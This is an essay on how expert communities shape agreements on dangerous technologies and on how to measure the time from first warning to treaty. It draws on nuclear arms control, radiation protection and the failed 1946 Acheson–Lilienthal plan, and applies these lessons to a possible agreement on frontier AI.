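# How governance communities form around dangerous technologies, and how long agreements take to arrive

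## How the time from warning to agreement is counted

Scientists who work on a dangerous technology have often warned about it years or decades before governments agreed on any rules. In the meantime, a smaller group of specialists, including physicists, biologists, lawyers and officials, may form and work out what a rule could look like and how to check that states follow it. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy aim. Research on how these communities form and how long their agreements take draws on the histories of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer, nuclear accidents and pandemics.

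People who write about artificial intelligence now read these histories to judge whether states could reach an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) in time, if they needed one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five existing security arrangements for lessons on how to design such an agreement. Other writers use the same record to estimate how many years agreements take, and the estimate depends heavily on which events they count as the start and the end.

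### Six dates

For any technology, a historian can try to date six events:

1. First warning: the earliest documented statement by qualified people that the technology poses a specific danger needing control.
2. Formation of an expert community, in the sense just given.
3. Opening of formal talks between governments.
4. Agreed text: the negotiators settle the wording. The stretch from the opening of formal talks to this point is the negotiation time.
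5. Entry into force: the agreement begins to bind.
6. Working verification: the parties have methods in operation for checking that others are keeping the agreement.

Official records give the exact dates when a text was agreed and when it entered into force. The date of the first warning is less certain, because someone could always find an earlier letter in an archive. An expert community has no official founding date, so anyone who dates one has to choose a marker, such as the first regular meetings or the first technical report that specialists from rival states wrote together.

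The events can also happen in a different order. The 1963 partial test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, covered only environments where both sides thought their existing detection systems could police it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, so working verification came before the text. Inspection can also come long after a treaty takes effect. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance, to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to ease the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The resulting inspection agreement took effect in December 1980, ten years after the treaty itself, according to the U.S. State Department's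 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspection or verification, as Wasil and colleagues point out, so it has no date for the last event on the list.

### What signing a treaty does

The basic rules for making treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its form and content. At an international conference, adoption requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

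The next step is signature, which does not bind a state to a treaty that requires ratification. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes it as a sign that the state is willing to continue the process. The signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is a state's consent to be bound by a treaty. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. In both cases the state normally gives a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official papers.

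A treaty enters into force under the terms its negotiators wrote. Many treaties take effect once a fixed number of states have consented, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that some also require consent from a particular category of states. If a treaty sets no such terms, it takes effect when every negotiating state has consented.

These terms can add years to the count. The partial test ban needed ratification only by its three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. They signed it on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force 66 days later. The Vienna Convention was far less contentious but took more than ten years, from May 1969 to January 1980. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would extend the ban underground, has had an agreed text since September 1996. According to the reference publisher EBSCO,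 it had not entered into force by August 2026 because nine states whose ratification it requires had no ratification in place. One of them, Russia, had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Even a treaty that is in force binds only the states that have joined it. Argentina and Pakistan signed the partial test ban in August 1963, but Argentina did not deposit its ratification until 1986 and Pakistan until 1988, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*. The treaty took effect for each of them on the day of deposit. France and China, which had nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, never signed it.

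Depositaries are the safest source for these dates, because popular and even scholarly accounts conflate the steps. The U.S. Senate consented to the partial test ban on 24 September 1963 and President Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, but the U.S. National Archives says the Senate ratified it on 24 September. The British list shows more than twenty other countries signing in London on 8 August, but the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) says other countries could sign only from 10 October, the day the treaty entered into force. Reference works also disagree on when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was adopted. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives 12 June 1968, when the UN General Assembly commended the text, while the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear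 Weapons* gives 1 July, when the treaty opened for signature.

Errors of a few weeks hardly matter over decades. Mistaking adoption for entry into force is more serious, because it shortens the time counted for the Non-Proliferation Treaty by almost 21 months and counts the comprehensive test ban as finished even though it has not entered into force.

### Treaties, declarations and professional rules

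Governments can also agree on an aim or a shared view in a political declaration, which creates no legal duty. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" for this reason, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, which gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example. But whether a declaration is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty.

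More than twenty countries, including the United States and China, have already agreed to a political declaration on AI that no parliament had to ratify. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in 2023, acknowledged risks from the misuse and misalignment of advanced systems and called for international cooperation.

In professional self-regulation, scientists or companies adopt rules for their own work without involving states, and colleagues, employers, funders and customers press them to comply. These rules can take effect the day people accept them, but they apply only to those people. A government that wants the forbidden work done can usually find others to do it.

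So a claim that agreement on some technology "took five years" may refer to any of the three, and a declaration after five years is a much smaller achievement than a treaty with inspectors. But legal force is an imperfect guide to results. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in the AI Safety Fundamentals course readings *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that states have routinely violated binding treaties and have sometimes held back with no formal agreement in place. He thinks fear of retaliation in kind deters them, and that a treaty mainly gives them a clear line to coordinate on. If he is right, the date a treaty enters into force may be earlier or later than the date states changed their behaviour.

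### One technology, several answers

For nuclear weapons, reasonable counts of the time from warning to agreement differ widely, depending on which agreement is chosen as the end date. On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission with the aim of "entirely eliminating the use of atomic energy for destructive purposes." Scientists had raised the alarm earlier that year, but the count here starts with the proposal because it has an exact date. The possible end dates are the signing of the partial test ban, the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 26 May 1972, the date of two accords between Washington and Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on those accords records that they were the first to limit the two countries' missile defences and offensive missile forces.

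| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of 1945 | Partial test ban signed, 1963 | 18 years |
| Warnings of 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty signed, 1968 | 23 years |
| Warnings of 1945 | First limits on superpower arsenals, 1972 | 27 years |
| Test-ban talks open, May 1955 | Partial test ban text initialled, July 1963 | 8 years |
| Final three-power meetings open, 15 July 1963 | Partial test ban text initialled, 25 July 1963 | 10 days |

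Every line is correct. The ten-day figure is the easiest to misuse, because someone could quote it to show how fast great powers can move once they want to, without mentioning the long years of discussion beforehand. The U.S. State Department credits the speed to those discussions, which had clarified positions and narrowed the disagreements. By July 1963 the Soviet Union had also agreed to leave out underground tests, which removed the hardest dispute over inspection.

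The count is longer if it ends only when an agreement achieves what the three governments proposed in November 1945. No agreement has done that, so the wait has lasted almost 81 years so far.

### Choosing the start with hindsight

Someone who already knows that a treaty exists can look back and choose a warning that suits it. The count for the test ban could start from more than one. One of the treaty's stated aims was to end radioactive contamination of the environment. That danger became real to the public in March 1954, when an American test at Bikini atoll was almost twice as powerful as expected and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Counted from Bikini, the treaty took a little over nine years. The figure of 18 years starts from warnings about atomic war, which is a different danger. The figure of 27 years to 1972 has a similar weakness, because it starts in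 1945, when no state had strategic nuclear missiles or defences against them.

Which warnings people remember also depends on what happened later. In 1960 John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Five had tested a weapon by then. Even now it is hard to tell whether he was wrong about the danger or whether warnings like his helped to avert it. Warnings about technologies that proved harmless tend to drop out of the record, so a list of famous warnings makes experts look more far-sighted than they were.

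A partial remedy is to define a first warning before looking at how each case ended, apply the same definition to every technology, and report results for more than one starting point. Deciding what makes a danger "specific" still requires judgement. The problem is worse for AI because the outcome is not yet known, and future historians could count from any of several quite different statements.

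### Counting only the successes

Most collections of case studies consist of agreements that exist. The five in the review by Wasil and colleagues are the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention with its inspectorate, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The failures it covers are mainly broken rules, along with one treaty that never took effect, START II. Choosing existing agreements makes sense when the purpose is to learn how to build an institution, but it cannot show how often states try and fail to reach an agreement, or how long agreements typically take.

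Counting only the dangers that led to agreements makes the average wait look too short. Suppose experts warn of five dangers in the same year. Three lead to agreements, after 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other two still have none after 40. The average wait for the three agreements is 15 years. Across all five dangers, it is at least (10 + 15 + 20 + 40 + 40) / 5 = 25 years, and that minimum rises for as long as the last two remain without agreements. Statisticians have methods for handling such unfinished cases, but they can use them only if the cases are in the data.

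The agreements that were reached were probably also the easier ones to reach. Scharre argues that arms control was simpler when only two great powers had to take part, and that complete bans have fared better than complicated rules on use. If so, a sample of successful agreements will over-represent those with few parties and simple rules, and its timings may not apply to a problem that involves many parties and an unclear line between allowed and banned uses.

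One way to correct for this is to look for failures as well. The same course readings include a history of the 1945 and 1946 plans to put atomic energy under international ownership, which won wide support but came to nothing. They also include an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) that compares the successful Montreal Protocol on ozone with the much weaker Kyoto Protocol on climate. But the lack of a treaty is hard to interpret, because it may mean that states refused to cooperate, that they showed restraint without one, or that the danger was never as large as the experts feared.

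### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theories of expert influence address why governments would listen to specialists and when they would ignore them, but not how long agreements take. Case histories record the order of events and the people involved, and they are the best way to find out what delayed a particular agreement. But each history happened only once, so we can't observe, for example, how the 1950s would have gone without the nuclear tests at Bikini.

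Statistics on many negotiations can give a typical length and the spread around it, but they do little to explain why any one negotiation took so long. A dataset full of routine treaties may also be a poor guide to a treaty that affects the military balance between great powers.

The evidence for AI is of three other kinds. Observing the people and institutions now working on AI governance can show which of the six events have already happened. Technical studies of verification examine whether inspectors could check an AI agreement with the tools they have, and what they would still need to build. Only forecasts date the agreement directly, and those dates depend on every choice described above. Two forecasters can appear to disagree by a decade when one means a signed declaration and the other means a treaty in force with inspectors at work.

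## Theories of how expert communities shape agreements

Most research on how experts influence international agreements builds on a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In its opening article, *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked how governments work out what they want when they do not understand a problem. Haas thought officials depend on specialists to tell them what is at stake in technical problems, such as a possible threat to an ozone layer that nobody can see. He therefore rejected, for these problems, the assumption in many theories of international relations that a state knows its own interests and only has to pursue them.

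He also pointed out how much technical work governments had taken on. Around 1950, 70 independent countries had 850 ministries, or about 12 each. By 1975, 140 countries had 2,500, or nearly 18 each.

### Who belongs to an epistemic community

The definition of an epistemic community comes from Haas, who adds that the experts need an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers want. They may come from different disciplines, and each of the four things they share has its own role:

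1. Values, which give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about cause and effect, which come from their analysis of the problem and link possible policies to likely results.
3. Standards of proof, by which they judge what counts as knowledge in their field.
4. A policy aim, meaning that they apply their skills to a common set of problems in the belief that people will be better off.

Haas uses the first two features to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy:

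| | Shared beliefs about cause and effect | No shared beliefs about cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

In the politics of whaling, whale biologists formed an epistemic community, industry managers were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Haas says that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, while an interest group would carry on. This standard is demanding, and historians can apply it only where the evidence turned against a group.

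Members of an expert community don't have to be natural scientists or come from several countries. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), for example, gives an American community a key role in the spread of nuclear arms control.

### From uncertainty to agreement

The process Haas describes begins when officials face a problem whose causes or consequences they do not understand. Often a crisis makes them realise this, although a scientific finding that reaches the news can too. Haas uses "uncertainty" to mean ignorance of how some physical or social process works, rather than of what a rival government intends. In practice the two can overlap. When considering a nuclear test ban, for example, officials must judge whether a rival would cheat, but they need seismologists to tell them whether instruments would detect the cheating.

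The officials then turn to specialists. Haas thinks leaders are unusually open to advice at this point because they can't tell which policy would help them stay in power, and because their standing procedures may not fit the problem.

Next, the specialists explain what is causing the problem and what different policies would probably do. Sometimes they tell officials directly where the country's interests lie. They may also point out which parts of the problem matter and let officials work out those interests themselves. They can also rule out some options as unworkable before a politician sees the list.

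An expert community's influence can change greatly over time, as it did in the history of trade in services. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarises William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's study of that history. At first, governments did not discuss services as a form of trade, and they thought opening the sector to foreign competition was risky. A network of experts convinced them that opening it would benefit the public, and governments added services to the world trade talks. The experts' influence then declined.

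Experts keep their influence longer if they gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Experts in other countries may give their own governments similar advice because they have met the same ideas through conferences, journals and joint research. A government that has accepted the advice can also press other governments to adopt it. If enough governments come to see the problem the same way, they may find terms they can all accept.

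*Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) describes expert influence on policy as an evolutionary process. Experts propose a new policy (innovation), and it spreads between countries through their contacts (diffusion). Political leaders, with the experts' help, then adopt some ideas and pass over others (selection). The adopted ideas survive mainly through the institutions that the experts helped create (persistence). Adler and Haas accept that much depends on whether states use their power to support the experts' ideas.

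### Radiation protection

Radiation experts have gone through most of these steps without a treaty. In 1928, specialists in the medical use of radiation at the International Congress of Radiology set up the committee that became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The commission is now a charity registered in England and Wales, and ICRP's *Governance* describes it as a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries.

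The commission has no legal authority, but according to Serwer (2024), in *Could the Norms for International Radiation Protection Be a Model for Pharmaceuticals?*, it has recommended widely respected norms for almost a century. He attributes this success to the way its members deliberate together. They choose their own colleagues, and they include people concerned with the benefits of radiation as well as its effects on health.

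The main uncertainty is about low doses of radiation. High doses injure people, but any cancers that low doses cause are hard to pick out among the many cancers with other causes. This became a problem for governments everywhere after 1945, as the nuclear industry exposed more workers and weapons tests spread fallout.

The commission deals with the uncertainty by assuming that the added risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. This assumption is known as the linear no-threshold model. Officials can then weigh any exposure against its benefits, even though nobody can measure the harm directly. In 2026 the commission's chair, Werner Rühm, called the model a practical framework for making policy under uncertainty, ICRP reported.

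The recommendations reach national law through other organisations. According to *International Guidance, Legislation and Regulations*, a guide from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA), the commission draws on a United Nations scientific committee's regular reviews of the research when it makes recommendations for workers, patients and the public. The IAEA and other bodies base their safety standards on the recommendations, and governments around the world write them into law. Countries with no experts on the commission have adopted them too. The experts' influence here comes more from writing the text that standards bodies copy than from holding government posts, as in Haas's account.

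The system has lasted partly because the commission keeps revising it. Its current recommendations date from 2007. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency calls them a key tool for regulating exposure, and a group of experts at the agency contributes to the revisions. But a firm rule can also make the science look more certain than it is. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, setting standards where the science is uncertain tends to damage trust in those standards.

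Radiation protection was a relatively easy case for experts. A state that protects its own workers from radiation gives no military advantage to a rival and does not need to check whether the rival does the same. Hospitals and nuclear companies also benefit from a common standard. The case is therefore good evidence that experts can decide the content of rules that governments already have reasons to want, but much weaker evidence that they can persuade states to give up something they value.

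A technical subject with many experts does not always produce a body like this one, even when there is little political conflict. For example, Serwer notes that no international mechanism sets norms for registering medicines.

### Policy windows and timing

Haas's theory describes the order of events but not their timing. The political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues come up for decision in the U.S. federal government.

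Kingdon describes three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists develop solutions, sometimes long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the public mood.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change creates a chance to act. Major change becomes likely if someone brings together a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics before the window closes. Windows often close quickly, because public attention moves on or a sympathetic official leaves office.

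If Kingdon is right, faster work by experts can bring an agreement forward by many years or not at all. Suppose windows open 5 years and 20 years after the first warning. Experts who have a solution ready in year 6 must wait until year 20. Finishing one year earlier could have brought the agreement forward by 15 years, but finishing in year 6 instead of year 19 makes no difference. Experts usually can't know in advance which situation they are in, so they have a reason to prepare early.

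Cholera may be a case in which the solution came last. Epidemics had long made the problem obvious, but scientists disagreed for years about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. Cross writes that they settled the question in the late 1890s, and that this allowed governments to enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

Cross describes a study of the European Union's acid rain policy by Anthony Zito, who also concluded that experts are more likely to have influence early, when nobody yet knows what change would cost, existing policy is unclear and a crisis has left officials unsure what to do.

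Kingdon was writing about a single government. A treaty needs favourable conditions in every capital whose consent matters, and they have to last long enough to overlap. Overlapping windows should be rarer than windows in one country, so agreements between many states should tend to take longer. But hindsight is as much of a problem here as in choosing a first warning, because once a treaty exists, a historian can always say that a window must have been open.

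### The case for power and interest

Many political scientists explain agreements mainly by the power and interests of states. They can accept most of the history that Haas describes and still doubt that the experts made much difference. In their view, states reach an agreement when the most powerful among them expect to gain from it, and specialists then fill in the details.

Governments also choose which experts to listen to. Suppose a leader already wants to limit a weapon and appoints advisers who favour limits. The advisers recommend limits and the government adopts them, so the advisers appear influential even though their advice changed nothing. If the leader had wanted to build more weapons, different experts would have been appointed and would have appeared just as influential.

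When experts disagree, a government can find expert support for more than one policy. In South Africa, for example, the political scientist Jeremy Youde has described how groups with different beliefs about the cause of AIDS competed for influence.

Haas himself supplies much of the evidence that experts have limited influence on policy. He says that officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, to put off a decision or to have someone to blame if the policy fails. Earlier studies of scientists in American policymaking had found that their influence was slight and short-lived. Research on technical cooperation between countries had found that governments were no more willing to give up their independence on technical matters than on security. Haas also cites John Ikenberry's study of how Britain and the United States planned the post-war economy, which found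 that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested.

Another critic, Ronald Krebs, accepts in Cross's summary that specialists may dominate on the effects of pollution or the details of using military force, but doubts that leaders rely on them for basic questions of foreign policy. He also suspects that experts may simply reflect the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts end up in coalitions and bargaining like everyone else, so ordinary bargaining theory applies to them.

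These objections should apply most strongly to weapons, because an arms agreement can change the balance of power between its parties. If the critics are right, the time between a warning and a treaty depends mostly on how long the main states' interests take to align, and earlier work by experts would not shorten it much.

But this explanation can become circular. If the only evidence that a treaty served a state's interests is that the state signed it, no treaty could count against the theory. Its supporters need to identify those interests from other evidence, such as military plans or the costs to industry. Haas also points out that experts whom leaders bring in for political reasons sometimes steer policy towards goals those leaders never had in mind. He notes that in the dispute over the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company stuck to their scientific beliefs even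 when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs.

### Twenty years later

By 2013 the theory had many critics but had changed little, and Cross set out to answer them. One objection was that experts often lack access to the people who decide. She replies that many experts already work inside government. Some governments create expert groups themselves, as the European Commission has done with its panels of "wise men". She argues that such a group can still become an epistemic community if its members develop a common purpose that goes beyond their official jobs.

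This answers the question of access well, but it makes the selection problem worse. Cross notes that the U.S. government initially selected the arms control experts in Adler's study. When a government picks experts and then follows their advice, it is even harder to tell who influenced whom.

She also disputes the importance of crises. Governments face uncertainty almost all the time, so she doubts that the amount of uncertainty can predict when experts will succeed. A crisis may lead officials to ask for advice, but they may still reject it, and they may listen only to experts who were well known before it began. She thinks experts can also change policy gradually, without a crisis.

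Her own explanation is cohesion. She expects a closely knit community to persuade governments more often than a divided one, and suggests measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Members with strong ties can often settle disagreements on substance, and officials are more likely to trust a group that presents a single position.

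Some of her evidence comes from interviews with senior officers on the European Union's military committee, who told her that they easily reach a consensus on their advice. When their capitals give them firm instructions that conflict with that consensus, they often stay away and send deputies to read the instructions out. This suggests that professional ties can sometimes compete with national orders. But these officers serve countries that cooperate closely and have no reason to fear attack from one another, so the finding may not apply to experts from rival powers.

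Cross offers the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test. Researchers would need to measure a community's cohesion before they know whether it succeeded, because any winning group can look united afterwards. Haas also says that experts who agree with one another have not necessarily found the truth.

She also wants to widen the definition to include diplomats, judges, military officers and religious leaders, since professional knowledge does not have to be scientific. She excludes activists whose main motive is moral, and whole disciplines whose members do not agree on policy. A broader definition gives researchers more cases to compare, but it would also make the theory harder to disprove, because they could more easily find an epistemic community behind almost any agreement.

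### How a historical case could separate the theories

A historian can begin by checking whether a government changed its position before or after it heard the experts' case. If it changed afterward, while its military situation and costs stayed the same, the experts probably had some influence. If it changed first and then promoted experts who agreed, the government's interests explain the change better.

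Haas recommends reconstructing what the experts believed from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. These experts are often the people who appear repeatedly on delegate lists or who drafted the background papers. The historian then needs to trace their contact with officials and work out which other policies the government might have adopted without the experts.

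The case that experts influenced a policy is stronger if documents show that officials took up a particular argument, changed a stated position because of it and gave up an option they had preferred. The order of events alone is not enough, because experts usually propose many ideas before a government changes course, and at least one is likely to resemble the final policy.

Historians can also follow Haas's suggestion and compare states where an expert community was active with states where it was not, and the same state before and after the community became active. If states with similar power, industries and exposure to the danger behaved differently depending on whether they had the experts, that would support his theory. If they behaved alike, that would favour the explanation based on interests, unless the states without experts had copied the others.

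Haas cites mixed evidence on whether agreement among experts leads governments to adopt similar policies. He acknowledges many cases in which states reacted differently to the same expert evidence, including some from studies of pesticide regulation in Britain, Canada and the United States. So expert agreement is not enough to make governments act alike, though it may still influence some of them.

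Fair comparisons are especially hard to make for dangerous technologies. The countries with the most nuclear physicists, for example, were often those with nuclear weapons, so they differed from other countries in interests as well as expertise. Comparing one country over time avoids some of this difficulty. If a government dismisses its experts but keeps their policy while its rivals and costs stay the same, it no longer needs their advice to see the policy as worthwhile. That could mean it never needed the experts, or that they had already persuaded it, and only records from before they arrived could show which.

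## Nuclear scientists' warnings and the failed plan for international control, 1939–1949

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs before anyone knew whether they were possible. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. In 1936 he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He still had no material that would sustain a chain reaction. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them.

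### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. He warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and suggested that physicists hold back their results. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to wait. But that spring Joliot-Curie's group published evidence that each splitting atom releases several neutrons, enough in principle for a chain reaction, and Szilard and Fermi then published too.

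American physicists agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on uranium, but physicists around the world already knew the basic science. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this probably meant the Americans were building a bomb.

In 1939 Szilard also tried to get the United States to start work on the weapon. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one, and asking the government to secure uranium and help speed up the experiments. Albert Einstein signed it in August. The letter did not mention international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count Szilard among the scientists who pressed hardest for an American bomb programme.

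The first official response to the scientists' warning was to build the bomb. Scientists who feared a German bomb had good reason to want an American one first, and most proposals for limits came only once Germany was losing the war.

### Warnings from inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb with British help, was secret, so its scientists could raise concerns only through official channels. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and in a memorandum that July he warned of an arms race after the war. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on international control. He did not explain how control would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet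 citizens.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up international inspections.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote two further warnings. A committee led by the metallurgist Zay Jeffries wrote one of them, the Jeffries report, in November 1944. The report dealt mainly with the uses of nuclear science after the war, but it also warned that the United States could not keep its lead and called for an international body with police powers.

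Seven scientists, including Szilard, wrote the Franck report in June 1945 under the physicist James Franck. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American proposal to ban the weapon. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They also expected other countries to build their own within a few years, however well the United States kept its secrets.

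The same month, an official panel of four other project scientists advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Officials could therefore cite expert support for their existing plans, as critics of Haas's theory would expect.

Secrecy also kept the best estimates out of the debate. From November 1945, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that secrecy rules had stifled Bush, Conant and Szilard, who thought it would take far less time, and that Groves could win arguments by citing information his opponents had never seen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

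### The scientists' movement after Hiroshima

Once the bomb was public knowledge, the scientists could organise openly. By the end of 1945 they had formed several groups that campaigned for international control, and about thirty scientists had gone to Washington to lobby. They gave interviews, speeches and radio talks, and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the weapon's effects.

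The scientists spent much of their effort trying to correct the belief that there was a single "atomic secret" which the United States could guard or give away. They had limited success. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have the bomb.

Many officials respected the scientists' knowledge of physics but not their political judgment. Truman called Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, a "cry-baby scientist" after they met in October 1945. George Kennan, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, thought the scientists he met in 1946 were politically naive.

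The American government nevertheless adopted international control as its policy within months. In November 1945, Bush gave the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, a plan in which the United Nations would first spread scientific information and then set up inspections, and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had previously taken a harder line, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he changed his mind after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. This fits the explanation based on interests better than the one based on expert influence, although an expert supplied the content of the new policy.

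Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up the next month. Byrnes then needed a proposal to put before the commission.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

Byrnes gave the task to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its instructions were to study the controls and safeguards needed "to protect this Government" (Acheson, 1946). The committee passed the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired them, and Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

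Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the plan. They worked on it almost full time for more than seven weeks. At first they disagreed widely and expected only to list some options, but after a month they agreed on the essentials. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

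The consultants unanimously rejected the first idea they considered, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Reactors and enrichment plants operate in much the same way whether their product goes into a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. Inspection would also require a huge staff. One estimate was 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion.

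The consultants doubted that capable scientists would want to work as inspectors, because the job consisted largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. As long as countries competed for uranium and nuclear plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

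Their alternative was to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether and give it to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The list had four entries:

1. Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium.
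2. Enriching uranium.
3. Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it.
4. Research on atomic explosives.

The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of both metals and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, operate small research reactors and, later, run certain power reactors under licence.

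This division made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors do not have to work out where its ore is going, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. To make this practical, the consultants relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium, and rich deposits of either were thought to be fairly rare.

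Some inspection would remain, mostly of raw materials. The Authority's geologists and engineers would do much of it in the course of their work. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might apply to an international court, which could ask the country concerned to let them in.

### How much warning a violation would give

A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think guards could stop it. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the major countries so that the others would have similar facilities to fall back on. A seizure would be an obvious warning. The country would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect a war, according to Famous Trials' online copy of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

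The licensed power reactors were to use denatured fuel, with an added isotope that made it a poor explosive. Removing the isotope would require a plant like the enrichment works at Oak Ridge, but smaller. The consultants thought a country that took the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

Critics attacked this part of the plan almost at once, and Groves convened a group of project scientists to examine it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a Department of State press release of 9 April, contains a statement signed by twelve of them. They estimated that building the separation plant and processing enough fuel would take one to three years, but said it would be unwise to count on even one year if a country might already have such a plant. The warning time therefore depended on the Authority being sure that no hidden plants existed. In some cases,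 the denatured material could also still make a weaker bomb.

The consultants accepted that even if the plan worked as intended, a violation would restart the arms race with the main powers roughly level. They thought a government would be less likely to break the agreement if it would have no advantage in the race that followed, and that a year was long enough for the others to respond.

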